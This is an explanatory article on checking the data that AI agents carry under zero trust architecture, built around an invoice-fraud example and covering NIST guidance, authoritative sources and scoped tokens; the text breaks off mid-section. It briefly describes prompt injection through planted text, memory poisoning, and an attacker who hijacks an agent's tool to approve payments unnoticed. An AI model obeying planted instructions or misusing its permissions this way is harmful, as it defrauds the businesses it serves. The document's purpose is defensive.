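# Verifying data carried by autonomous agents under zero trust architecture

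## Zero trust, software agents and the data they carry

Zero trust architecture is an approach to computer security in which the system evaluates each request on its own, without trusting a requester because of its place on the network or a check it passed earlier. Organisations use it to control who can access which files, applications and machines. Software agents are a newer kind of requester that strains this approach. A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal on someone's behalf, today usually by means of a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language). When an agent asks a system to pay a bill or change a record, it includes data in the request, such as an account number, an amount or a passage from an email. There may be good reason to grant the agent access but none to rely on the account number it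 supplies. Checking the data starts with access control but is a separate task.

### Where zero trust came from and what it requires

Older network security concentrated on the perimeter. A firewall kept outsiders out, and anyone logged in on the inside could reach a wide range of resources. An attacker who got through could then move from machine to machine with little to stop them. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) trace the ideas behind zero trust to a US defence strategy named "black core", which moved attention from the perimeter to individual transactions, and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the limits of a single static defence around a large network. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester.

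Rose and colleagues wrote their document for NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published it as Special Publication 800-207 to guide federal agencies. Other organisations may use it voluntarily. In 2020, Rose and colleagues judged the market too immature for widespread adoption because no single product supplied all the necessary parts. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example implementations that the team and 24 collaborators built from commercial technology.

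The approach comes down to seven tenets, which Rose and colleagues describe as an ideal that a given organisation may not fully reach. In plain words:

1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource.
2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever on the network it begins. A request from a desk at head office has to meet the same requirements as one from a hotel.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs. Permission to use one resource does not open the next.
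4. A dynamic policy determines access. It takes in the identity of the requester and the state of the application and device, and it may also take in behaviour, time and place.
5. The organisation monitors the security of every device it owns or admits. A laptop with known vulnerabilities may get less access, or none.
6. Authentication (establishing who the requester is) and authorisation (establishing what the requester may do) come before access, and the system may repeat them while the work goes on.
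7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

The tenets cover work inside an organisation or with partner organisations. Rose and colleagues exclude anonymous public and consumer-facing processes because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. Registered customers fall in between, since a company can set password rules for them but has little say over their devices. This limit affects any company that receives invoices, because the tenets apply at least partly to a supplier with a login on the buyer's portal but not to a stranger who writes to the public accounts mailbox.

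### How a request reaches a resource

The two central components of a zero trust architecture are a policy decision point, which decides whether a request may go ahead, and a policy enforcement point, which lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which grants, denies or revokes access, and a policy administrator, which carries out the engine's decision by opening or closing the path between requester and resource.

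Their typical case is an employee whose company laptop needs to connect to a human resources database. A small program on the laptop (they call it a "device agent", and it has nothing to do with AI) picks up the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, which hands it to the policy engine. The engine then runs a "trust algorithm" over several inputs:

- the request itself, including the software and operating system behind it
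- a database of users and programs with their privileges
- a database of devices and their known condition
- the requirements for reaching this particular resource
- reports about current threats

Some organisations require a request to meet every criterion in the algorithm, while others have the algorithm compute a score that must pass a threshold. If the request passes, the administrator sends the laptop and a gateway in front of the database what they need to connect, such as a session key, and encrypted data starts to flow. The administrator can close the connection when the work ends, the session times out or the employee fails to reauthenticate.

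The engine may also use the requester's history. Rose and colleagues give the example of an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day and could trigger an alert by opening more than 100.

"Zero Trust Architecture" (NIST SP 800-207) calls the area beyond the enforcement point the implicit trust zone, where everyone has the level of trust that the last checkpoint established. It compares this zone to an airport boarding area, where passengers who have gone through security mix with staff and aircraft crew, and the airport treats all of them as trusted. The checkpoint cannot apply further policy to people who have passed it, so zero trust designers move it as close to the resource as they can and keep the zone behind it small. Airport security also does not check whether the figures in a passenger's contract are right, and an enforcement point can similarly admit an agent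 without checking whether the data it carries is correct.

### What an agent is and what it carries

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies describe an agentic system as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. Such a system also includes tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Unlike a text generator, which produces material for a person to use, an agent can act on what it produces, work towards a goal that its user has only loosely specified, and in some systems create further agents for parts of the task.

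Zero trust already accounts for software agents. Rose and colleagues use the word "subject" for anyone or anything that requests access, including applications and other non-human entities. They also foresaw that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task for them, although they were referring to programs that administer network security.

Suppose a supplier's agent sends a buyer's payment agent an invoice for €48,000. The invoice includes an order number and a bank account, and comes with a note that the supplier's bank details have changed. The payment agent reads both and asks the buyer's payment system to transfer the money. Each company is its agent's principal, the party for whom the agent acts. The payment system is the relying party because it has to decide whether to act on what the payment agent presents. Companies do change banks, but a fraudster can send a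 note with exactly the same wording as a genuine one.

An agent's carried data is everything it presents or relies on when it asks for an action. This data falls into five kinds, each of which needs a different type of check.

Credentials and grants establish who the agent is and what its principal lets it do. In the example, they are the key the payment agent uses to log in and the buyer's permission for it to pay supplier invoices. They are comparatively easy to manage because their issuer can confirm or withdraw them. They are also worth stealing, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about keys that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect badly.

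Facts and identifiers, such as the €48,000, the order number and the bank account, have correct values that are determined outside the agent. An agent can repeat a value exactly and still be wrong if the value was already wrong when the agent received it.

Retrieved text and tool results are whatever the agent has read or received during its task, such as the note about the bank details, a web page or the reply from a lookup service. A passage may contain both useful facts and wording that someone planted for the agent to treat as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.

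Instructions and constraints specify what the agent should do and avoid, for example "pay approved invoices on Friday" or "never pay more than the order". Verifying an instruction means checking who gave it, whether that party had the right to give it, and whether it has changed or lapsed since, because an instruction is neither true nor false.

Memory is what the agent has stored from earlier work, such as a note that the supplier once confirmed an account. If the agent stores the note without its source, a claim from an unverified email can look like an established fact when the agent retrieves it weeks later. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists memory poisoning among the current threats to agents in its guide *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026).

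A single sentence can belong to more than one kind. For example, "Our bank details have changed, please use the account above" reports a fact and gives an instruction, and it arrives as retrieved text. The supplier may be an excellent source for the fact, but it is not the principal of the buyer's payment agent, so it has no authority to give the agent orders.

### What the access decision leaves out

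In the invoice example, the payment agent presents a valid credential and runs on a well-maintained machine. Its role covers supplier payments, the request comes at an ordinary hour, and the company often pays that amount. The policy engine therefore grants access, the administrator opens the path, and the payment system receives the order. This satisfies every tenet of zero trust, but if the bank account belongs to a thief, the €48,000 still goes to the thief.

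The text of the NIST document supports this. Rose and colleagues require the system to ensure that "the subject is authentic and the request is valid", and infer that zero trust applies to two areas, authentication and authorisation. Although "the request is valid" could, taken alone, cover a correct account number, the questions they then pose concern confidence in the requester's identity, whether that confidence is enough for access, the condition of the device, and other factors such as time and location. The inputs to the trust algorithm likewise describe the requester, the device, the resource and current threats, and none of them supplies the correct account number for a supplier.

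An organisation can write the missing rule itself. Policies under the fourth tenet can govern actions as well as access, so a company could add "pay only to an account on the supplier's record". An enforcement point close to the payment system is a sensible place to apply it. The rule still needs a record to compare the invoice with, and the seven tenets leave the organisation to decide which record to use, how to query it and what to do when a query returns no answer. This is a limit of scope more than a fault, since Rose and colleagues set out to prevent unauthorised access and the spread of intruders through a network, and a false invoice requires neither.

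Monitoring behaviour is less helpful here. The personnel-records alert works because large-scale theft looks different from a normal day's work, but paying invoices is the payment agent's normal work. The company could pause the first payment to any new account. That would be prudent, but it would also hold up payments to every honest supplier that changes banks, and somebody would have to check each one. Anthropic warns in its guide that traditional access controls will not stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions. The invoice is an even harder case because the payment agent uses its permissions as intended, but with a wrong account number.

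### Five properties to check separately

For a relying party, it is more useful to treat the trustworthiness of data as five separate properties than as one quality, since each can fail while the other four hold. The cases below are variations on the invoice example.

| Property | Meaning | A case in which it alone fails |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The data is unchanged since a given party produced it. | A mail gateway rewrites the date format on the supplier's invoice. The supplier's digital signature no longer matches, although every value is still right. |
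| Origin | The party that appears as the source did produce the data. | A bookkeeping firm with the supplier's permission to issue invoices sends a correct one through the login of the supplier's own agent. The buyer's records name the wrong sender. |
| Authority | The party that produced the data had the right to state it or to order the action. | The supplier's delivery-scheduling agent announces the correct new bank account. The supplier allows only its finance department to announce such changes. |
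| Freshness | Someone confirmed the value recently enough, given how fast it can change. | The buyer last confirmed the account eight months ago. The account is still the right one, but nobody has looked since. |
| Truth | The value matches the facts. | A clerk at the supplier enters and confirms the new account this morning with two digits swapped. The finance department's agent signs the invoice and sends it at once. |

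In four of these cases the money would reach the right company, but the failures can still cause harm. A buyer who pays on an eight-month-old confirmation has been lucky, and if they keep doing so, they will sooner or later pay into a closed account or somebody else's. The bookkeeper's invoice would mislead anyone who later has to work out who sent what.

The swapped digits deserve the most attention because the evidence looks so good. The signature matches, the sender is who it claims to be, the right department sent the invoice, and the confirmation is only hours old. Only a comparison with another record would find the error, however much cryptography was added. This raises the question of which record determines the correct value.

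Zero trust addresses four of the five properties, but only for the requester and the connection. The second tenet calls for integrity and source authentication in all communication. Other tenets require the system to establish the requester's authority and to re-evaluate it as circumstances change. These assurances do not extend to the values inside the message. If someone alters an account number two steps before it reaches the payment agent's secure connection to the payment system, the connection will still deliver the altered number intact. The payment agent's authority to pay suppliers also does not give the sender of the invoice authority to redirect a payment.

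A company can check for this failure in a test environment. Its staff prepare one correct invoice and five copies, each altered to reproduce one of the cases in the table, and have the fully authorised payment agent submit all six. A payment system that relies on access control alone will pay all six. A better system will pay the correct invoice and flag the others, stating which property is at fault in each. The test includes a correct invoice because a system that blocks everything would otherwise pass.

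### What the official guidance of 2026 adds

NIST's work on agents in 2026 has focused mainly on identity. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth (2026) set out ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a log that it cannot alter should record its actions. NIST accepts that standards and technology do not yet meet every tenet. FedScoop's opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* proposes similar controls for US agencies: a distinct identity for every agent, authority tied to the task, and enforcement fast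 enough to keep up with software. These measures would help the buyer establish which agent asked for the payment and on whose behalf, but not whether the account was right.

The joint guidance of the six agencies comes somewhat closer. It deals mainly with agents that run on large language models and is intended for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, and they cite zero trust principles and the NIST document. They recommend that a central policy decision point verify identity and authorisation for each request while the agent is running, and that organisations require cryptographic signatures on authorised commands and instructions. An appendix moves from the connection to the content of messages, adding that message components should carry integrity and freshness checks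 before use.

The agencies say little about truth. They advise organisations to validate an agent's outputs by checking critical details against multiple sources. For the invoice, this would mean comparing the new account with something other than the invoice, which is sensible. But counting sources is a weak method by itself. The invoice, the covering note and the supplier's entry in the buyer's own database may all agree because somebody copied the database entry from the note.

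The agencies also describe a procurement case. An organisation gives an agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. The attacker can then modify contracts and approve payments without triggering alerts, while the logs show a trusted agent at work. The agencies blame excessive privileges, implicit trust between agents and weak identity controls, and better access control would have limited the damage. In the case of the €48,000 invoice, however, the payment agent could pay the wrong account even if it had only the privileges its job requires and none of its tools were compromised.

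The most restrictive advice in the guidance is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval before any high-impact action. A €48,000 transfer to a new account hardly seems low-risk, so the payment agent might prepare the payment, but a person would release it. That person would see the same invoice and note, and would need a source independent of both to check whether the account was the supplier's.

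## Naming the authoritative source for each item

The buyer should choose its independent sources before any invoice arrives, because an invoice and its covering note both suggest where to check the details. It can list these sources in a table with one row for each item the payment agent carries. In each row, staff record which decision depends on the item, who can confirm its correct value, how the payment system contacts that party, and what the system does if it cannot reach them.

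NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) already require something similar of organisations that check people's identities online. These organisations must document which attributes they need, such as a name or date of birth, and which sources they use to validate them. They must also have a policy for telling relying parties when a data source changes. Although the guidelines were written for checking people's identities, the same method applies to invoices.

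The table needs more than one author. Rose and colleagues recommend that data custodians and those responsible for the business process jointly develop the requirements for access to a resource. For the payment table, this would mean that accounts staff, who know what a wrong account number costs, work with the people who know which databases supply data to which others.

### What makes a source authoritative

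NIST calls the authority responsible for generating data the issuing source. An authoritative source is either an issuing source or a body with direct access to the information that issuing sources maintain. In the United States, for example, state motor vehicle departments issue driving licences. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators runs a service that gives access to these departments' licence data, and NIST counts this service as authoritative too.

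A credible source is further from the original than an authoritative one. It either holds information traceable to an authoritative source or gathers data from several places and compares them for accuracy, consistency and currency. NIST adds that credible sources are subject to regulatory oversight, and it accepts both authoritative and credible sources for validating a person's attributes. A regulated business directory that takes company names from the official register might qualify as credible, but a database entry copied from the covering note would not.

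The definition in NIST's *Glossary* is a little wider. It also includes sources that hold verified copies of the issuer's information, as long as the organisation has high confidence in those copies. The entry adds that organisations often decide as a matter of policy which sources are authoritative before using them. A buyer can therefore decide that a directory's well-kept copy of a company's registration is good enough for small payments, although the record still originates with the body that registers companies.

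A practical way to find the authoritative source is to ask whose record would have to change for the value itself to change. A directory that misspells a supplier's name does not change the name, but the supplier's bank can close its account regardless of what other databases contain.

### One record, several authorities

The buyer's supplier database looks like one source, but its fields come from different places. Grassi, Lefkovitz and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute Metadata*, proposed optional labels for keeping track of this. The "origin" of a value is whoever first created or captured it, and the "provider" is whoever passes it on. The "pedigree" describes how the value relates to its authoritative source. They designed the labels for facts about individuals, but the labels also fit the supplier's entry:

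- The buyer took the legal name directly from the company register, so its pedigree is "authoritative". Had the buyer bought the name from a data broker, it would be "sourced".
- The supplier typed the old bank account into a form. This makes it "self-asserted", even if the buyer verified it later.
- The buyer's software calculated a late-delivery score from past orders. The score is "derived", and the buyer is its origin.
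- The buyer assigned the supplier number itself. For this field the database is the original record.

The database is therefore the authoritative source for the supplier number but holds only a copy of the legal name, although both are in the same entry. A company that declares the whole database its "single source of truth" treats both as authoritative.

Grassi and colleagues also distinguish checking a document from checking a record. A letter on a bank's headed paper is a document, which a fraudster can forge. Where no authoritative record is available, they allow for comparing several less authoritative sources, such as the delivery addresses from a person's online purchases instead of the post office's record. This makes a value more likely to be right, but it does little to verify a new bank account, which has no history to compare.

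The buyer also needs answers to two questions about the account that are easy to mistake for one. The bank can confirm who holds the account, but only the supplier can confirm whether the supplier wants this payment to go there. A supplier may have several accounts, including one it keeps for a separate project, and the bank would correctly confirm its name on all of them. The supplier's confirmation is not enough on its own either, because a dishonest clerk there could confirm an account that belongs to the clerk.

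### The source table for the payment

With the account split in two, the table for the invoice has five rows.

| Carried item | Decision that depends on it | Who can settle it | How the payment system reaches them | If it cannot reach them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payment agent's permission to pay suppliers | Whether to accept an order from this agent | The buyer's authorisation service, which issued the grant | An address that administrators set in the payment system | Refuse the request |
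| Order number and €48,000 | Whether the buyer agreed to pay, and how much | The buyer's order system | An internal connection | Queue the invoice and try again |
| Supplier's legal name and registration number | Which company the buyer is paying | The company register in the supplier's country | The register's official service, which staff chose when they first took on the supplier | Use the last entry from the register if it is recent enough; hold payments to a new supplier |
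| Holder of the new account | Whether the account belongs to that company | The supplier's bank | Through the buyer's own bank | Hold the payment |
| The change of account | Whether the supplier wants its money there | The supplier's finance department | A telephone number on file since before the note arrived | Leave the old account on file, hold the payment and write to the address in the company register |

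The order system can confirm what the buyer agreed to pay but not whether the goods arrived, so a company that pays only on delivery would add a row for the warehouse record. Some rows may have nobody in the third column, and the buyer then needs a policy for acting without confirmation.

The telephone call is the slowest check in the table, but staff should make it even after the bank has confirmed the name, because no other check reaches the party with the right to redirect the money. The sender must not be able to change the number staff call, since a fraudster could announce a new telephone number in March and a new account in April. Staff should confirm new contact details through the old ones before saving them.

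### Carrying the data or a pointer to it

An agent can carry the data itself or a reference to where the data is held. *OpenID Connect Claims Aggregation 1.0* (Sakimura and Jay, 2025), a draft extension to OpenID Connect, describes both methods. OpenID Connect is a standard that lets one service tell another who a user is and pass on facts about them. An intermediary passes facts by value when it collects them from their sources and delivers them in one package, and by reference when it delivers only their location and the means of access. For the invoice, the payment agent could carry an extract signed by the company register, or it could carry the registration number and let the payment system fetch the entry.

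References are smaller than the data they replace. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, by Sakimura, Bradley and Jones, also lets an application that wants access to someone's data send either a signed request or a web address that points to it. Signing makes the request longer. In their example, the signed request takes up 797 bytes, while the web address has about 80 characters. They recommend keeping the address under 512 characters because many phones could not accept long ones. Size hardly matters for an invoice, but it would for a contract with hundreds of pages of annexes.

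Carrying data by value works better than carrying a reference when the source is offline. If the payment system already has the register's public key (the published half of a key pair, which lets anyone check a signature), it can check a signed extract without contacting the register. However, Sakimura and Jay allow the intermediary to collect facts before the relying party asks for them, so a value may be out of date when it arrives. A reference retrieves the current entry, but only while the register is online.

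The two methods expose information to different parties. When data is passed by value, the agent carrying the package can read it unless the sender encrypts it, and relying parties that compare the data they receive may be able to recognise the same person by an identifier in the package. When data is passed by reference, the agent need not see it, but the source learns who asked and when. If a reference works for anyone who has it, it gives them access to the data. Sakimura and colleagues therefore require an address that outsiders cannot guess, and recommend removing it after a reasonable time unless other access controls protect it.

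Naming the source can also reveal personal information. Grassi and colleagues point out that if an employer vouches for a woman's home address, whoever receives the address also learns where she works. They suggest that for moderately sensitive services it may be enough to know how someone verified a value, but not its source. A buyer that deals with sole traders could therefore omit the source from records it shares with other firms, though it needs to know the source for its own payments.

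Data carried by value passes through more parties, and its protection depends on the relying party checking the signature, which is easy to get wrong. According to AuthHero's *JWT-Secured Authorization Request (JAR)*, earlier versions of the login product read signed requests without verifying the signature, so any caller could forge their contents. Data fetched by reference bypasses the agent, but an attacker can alter the reference. The attacker might substitute another company's registration number, or supply an address that leads the payment system to a machine on the buyer's internal network. AuthHero now applies a guard before it fetches any address.

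For the payment, the strongest design leaves the account number out of the agent's order. The payment agent requests payment to a given supplier for a given order, and the system takes the account from its own file. A false note then can't redirect the payment unless someone changes the file, so the buyer can concentrate its checks on that change. The system should still compare the account on the invoice with the one on file. Otherwise it would miss both a fraud attempt and an honest supplier that has moved banks.

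### When two sources disagree

The comparison will sometimes produce two different values. Rose and colleagues let organisations give each data source a weight in the decision to grant access. Weighting makes sense for judging how suspicious a requester looks, but not for choosing between two account numbers. If the authoritative record has a weight of 0.5 and three copies have 0.2 each, the copies outweigh the record by 0.6 to 0.5, even if all three repeat the same mistake.

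When sources disagree about a field, the source named in the table for that field should prevail, even if several others contradict it or a newer copy exists. If the difference could change who receives the money or how much, the system should also hold the payment and report both values to a person. It should not quietly correct the invoice and proceed, because the mismatch may be the only sign of fraud. If two sources have an equal claim and the table does not settle it, the payment should wait until the table's owners choose one and record their choice.

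An application may send the same details twice, once inside the signed request and once in the open part of the web address. Sakimura and colleagues require the server to use only the signed details. The exception is the application's own identifier, which must be identical in both places, or the server returns an error.

If the bank confirms the account holder but the finance department says the change did not come from it, the two answers are consistent because they address different questions. A negative answer from either is enough to stop the payment.

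### Items that cross organisations

Suppose the buyer's order had shown €45,000. The supplier might reply that it raised its list prices last month and that the list determines the price. The buyer named the order system as the authoritative source in its table, but the supplier never agreed to that table.

The best time to resolve this is before the first order. Grassi and colleagues recommend that organisations agree in advance what an attribute means, which values and format it can have, and how often the provider will re-verify it. They can put these terms in a contract. A supply contract could add that the last order both sides confirmed sets the price, and that only the supplier's finance department can change the bank details.

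Technical standards help the parties express such terms, but the parties have to choose the authority themselves. ISO/IEC's *OpenID identity assurance 1.0* (2026) supports facts from external authorities and accommodates different trust frameworks, which are sets of rules for who may vouch for what. The buyer still has to decide which frameworks it accepts. Without an agreement, the sensible default is that each party's own table governs its actions. The supplier can dispute the debt, in court if necessary, but the buyer's payment system would not release another €3,000 based on the supplier's price list.

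### How this step fails

The most dangerous failure is to let the agent, or the sender behind it, supply the address of the source. A simple example is a note that ends "call this number to confirm". Software can make the same mistake. *Look ahead for provided claims in distributed/aggregated claims*, written by contributors to the OpenID standards, outlines messages that include an address and an access token for fetching facts such as a company's legal name and tax registration. A relying party that followed any such address would be checking those facts with a source the sender had chosen.

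Signatures alone do not solve this problem. In *Core 5.6.2. Aggregated and Distributed Claims text lacks guidance on signature validation*, Lodderstedt noted that the OpenID Connect standard did not specify how to check the signature on facts nested inside another provider's message. He suggested that the nested part name its issuer, so that the relying party could find the issuer's keys. But a forger can name itself as the issuer and sign with its own key, and the signature will match. Sakimura and Jay prevent this by requiring the relying party to check that it already trusts the issuer. An item may therefore identify a source on the buyer's list, but it must never add a source to that list.

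To test for this, staff set up a web address and a telephone line that confirm any detail, and put both in a test invoice with a false account. The payment system and the people who operate it pass if they hold the payment and contact neither. In a second version, staff send the buyer a request to update the supplier's telephone number, then send the false account a week later.

Another failure is mistaking a stale copy for the original. The payment system may keep its own copy of the supplier file for speed, and after a year or two nobody remembers that it is a copy. To check for this, staff can change the account in only the original file in a test environment, then submit an invoice with the old account. If the system pays, it is reading the copy. They can repeat the test for every row of the table, since each field may have its own copies.

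The third failure is a field without an owner. Purchasing may assume that accounts maintains the suppliers' telephone numbers, while accounts assumes that purchasing does. Staff can find such gaps by listing every field that the payment system uses, matching each to a row in the table, and asking the named owner to confirm one real value. If the named owner denies owning the field, there is a gap. Staff should also submit an invoice with a field the table does not cover, such as an instruction to pay a debt-collection firm instead of the supplier. The system should hold that invoice and report the unknown field, even if the order number, amount and supplier are correct.

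## Checking who sent the agent and what it may do

In the buyer's source table, the authorisation service settles whether the payment agent may pay suppliers. The payment system can ask that service directly, or the agent can bring a signed statement from it, called a token. Either way, the payment system has four questions to answer:

1. Which agent is making the request?
2. Whose authority is it using?
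3. Does the grant cover this action, this amount and this recipient?
4. Does the sender hold the cryptographic key to which the issuer tied the grant?

A yes to one of these does not answer the others. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, put this formally: authentication does not imply authorisation, and neither does delegation. A buyer may let its agent pay suppliers in general, while this particular payment still depends on the recipient, the circumstances, the version of the policy in force and the time. They define a request as

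q = (id, α, res, c, pid, n, t)

where id is the agent, α the action and its details, res the resource it affects, c the context, pid the policy version, n a number that the agent uses only once, and t the time. For the invoice, α would include the supplier and the €48,000. If the amount changes to €84,000, q changes too, and the payment system needs a new decision.

They propose that, for each request, the agent use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it satisfies the policy. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For example, a buyer could show that a payment falls within an internal limit without disclosing the limit. Their prototype implements only part of this and leaves out the context. They also consider guaranteeing that the agent carries out the same action the system authorised an open problem.

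### Identifying the agent

The quickest way to give an agent access is to hand it a person's password, and Fisher writes that this has become common for both personal and work accounts. If the payment agent logs in as an accounts clerk, the payment system cannot distinguish its orders from the clerk's. Any limit the buyer has set for agents then has no effect, and nobody can show who ordered a wrong payment. The same problems arise when an agent runs on the clerk's computer under the clerk's account. Fisher wants each agent to have its own identity, as does Booth in the October tenets. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a register of agents and their keys. Operators should regularly compare the register with the agents that are running, and refuse any agent or key not listed.

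Organisations can already identify programs. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives each workload (a running piece of software) a short-lived cryptographic identity in place of a stored password. It is an established specification, and Fisher counts it among the foundations that agent systems can use now. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) builds on it for software that works across several systems. The WIMSE specifications are still drafts at the IETF, which publishes internet standards. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) already uses two of them, one for the credential and one for proving that the sender holds its key.

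A workload identity belongs to a program and stays the same whatever the program does. The payment agent has the same identity when it pays an approved invoice as when it follows a planted instruction.

The supplier's agent is harder to identify because the buyer does not run the system that issues its credentials. In Nguyen and Husain's design, each organisation issues certificates to its own agents, and partners exchange only the public keys of their issuing authorities. A supplier's authority can certify only the supplier's agents. In their simulation, all forged-certificate attacks failed with this check, compared with 56% without it. The buyer could use the check to confirm that the invoice came from the supplier's agent, but not where that agent got the account number.

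### A token for the €48,000 payment

Once the payment system has identified the agent, it can read the grant. The table shows the main fields of a signed token and the short names programmers use for them.

| Field | Value in the example | What the payment system checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | The buyer's authorisation service | It already trusts this issuer, and the signature matches the issuer's key. |
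| Subject (sub) | The buyer | The money will leave the buyer's own account. |
| Acting party (act) | The payment agent | This is the agent that has connected. |
| Audience (aud) | The buyer's payment system | The name is its own. |
| Scope (scope) | Pay supplier invoices | The request is for this kind of action. |
| Expiry (exp) | 10:05, five minutes after issue | The time has not passed. |

The audience field is easy to neglect because everything seems to work without it. Suppose the authorisation service also issues tokens for a reporting tool. If the payment system doesn't check the audience field, anyone who breaks into the reporting tool can take the tokens they find there and try them on the payment system.

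None of the six fields contains the €48,000. A scope is usually a short label such as "pay supplier invoices", which covers a €48 bill as well as a €4.8 million one. Fisher points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of the OAuth authorisation standards that lets a token carry more detailed permissions. The buyer could add an order number, a supplier number and a maximum of €48,000. The payment system must then compare the payment order with each of them. The grant can omit the bank account, since the payment system takes it from the supplier's file.

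### Proving possession of a key

A bearer token works for anyone who presents it. Static API keys, the long passwords that programs use to call one another, have the same weakness. Fisher adds that organisations often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the payment agent writes its token to a log, anyone who reads the log before 10:05 can use it.

A key-bound token also contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key. For each request, the agent signs a short proof with the matching private key, which stays on the agent's machine, and the payment system checks the proof against the fingerprint. A thief who has copied only the token cannot produce this proof. DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession) adds this check to OAuth, and Fisher expects it to prevent many kinds of token theft. The DPoP proof covers the address and type of the request but not its contents, so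 protecting the amount requires a separate signature over the payment data.

Key binding has two limits. First, an attacker who steals both the token and the private key passes the check. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that their system cannot detect such a theft by itself, so somebody has to notice it and revoke the certificate. Second, an attacker who misleads the agent needs neither the token nor the key, because the agent will sign the request itself.

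### Passing authority along a chain

Agents often hand work to other agents, and each handover should reduce what the next agent can do. Suppose the buyer lets a coordinating agent pay this week's approved invoices, up to €200,000 in total, until Friday evening. The coordinating agent gives one invoice to the payment agent, with permission to pay €48,000 to one supplier within five minutes. The payment agent asks a helper to fetch the order, and the helper needs permission only to read that order.

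An agent may do only what every grant above it allows, so it is limited to the lowest amount, the recipients that appear in every grant, and the earliest expiry. If the coordinating agent mistakenly issued a grant for €300,000, the €200,000 limit would still apply.

Five tokens may each authorise €48,000, well within the limit, but together they authorise €240,000. A signed token cannot keep a running total, so the authorisation service has to subtract each grant from the remaining amount when it issues the token.

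Agents can hand over a task using OAuth token exchange, an IETF standard since 2020. An agent presents its token and asks the authorisation service for another, for a different audience or a smaller task. The new token can keep the buyer as its subject and record the payment agent as the acting party. It can also list earlier actors, but the relying party must base its decision on the current actor and treat the earlier ones as background. Token exchange does not guarantee that the new token grants less than the old one. The authorisation service has to enforce that at every exchange, because the payment system will not reconstruct the limits from the list of earlier actors.

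The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They want every delegation to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

### Transaction tokens

A payment may also pass through several of the buyer's internal systems, such as a gateway, a fraud filter and a ledger. If each of them received the agent's original token, a break-in at any one would expose it. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose a separate token for each transaction, which works as follows:

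1. The payment agent presents its access token to the gateway.
2. The gateway identifies itself to a transaction token service and sends it the access token, the purpose of the transaction and any details that need protection.
3. The service checks the request and issues a signed transaction token with a unique identifier. It leaves the original access token out, so that nobody can extract it later.
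4. Each internal system checks the signature, the expiry and whether the token is meant for its own group of systems, and passes the token on unchanged.

One example is an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. The signed part of the token contains the action, the stock and the quantity, so a compromised system in the middle cannot change 100 shares to 1,000 unnoticed. The token expires after six minutes.

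A transaction token's expiry can work against the principle of shrinking authority, because Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow the token to outlast the one the gateway presented if the service's policy permits it. A buyer that wants the earliest expiry to apply has to configure this itself.

Anyone who copies a transaction token can replay it while it is valid. A system can store the identifiers it has seen and refuse repeats, although Tulshibagwale and colleagues concede that this is hard when several copies of the system run without shared records. The effort is worthwhile for a payment system because a successful replay could send another €48,000.

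Version 11 of the draft dates from 30 July 2026. The working group has reached consensus on it and plans to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December, so it is close to becoming a standard. A related draft, IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), adds one field for the agent performing the action and another for the person or system that set it to work.

### NIST's position

In his August post, Fisher argues that most identity problems with agents are old ones. Companies share passwords, issue keys that never expire and grant more access than a task needs. Agents make these habits more dangerous because they work faster than people and try more routes to a goal. He thinks organisations can already issue narrow, short-lived tokens for a specific audience, although the standards still need to evolve. He also warns against relying heavily on human approval, since people who receive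 too many requests start approving them by habit.

This seems right for the buyer's own payment agent, where the buyer controls the authorisation service, the agent and the payment system. It is less reassuring for consumer services, where Fisher accepts that a company has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if they share a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association for authentication standards, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but that work is at an early stage.

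NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence runs a project on the subject, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre began with a concept paper and collected public comments, which Fisher's post draws on. It plans further posts, an online resource hub and formal publications, and intends to study how existing and emerging standards work in practical agent systems. The ten tenets Booth set out in October are design principles, so the buyer still has to choose its own token format and limits. NIST has also published draft guidance on managing tokens.

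### Signed purchase mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies similar ideas to shopping. Google announced it in September 2025 to let a merchant verify that a user authorised an agent to make a particular purchase. Suppose the buyer orders the same goods by card from the supplier's online shop. AP2 uses two signed records, called mandates:

- The checkout mandate goes to the merchant. It covers the items and the terms of the purchase.
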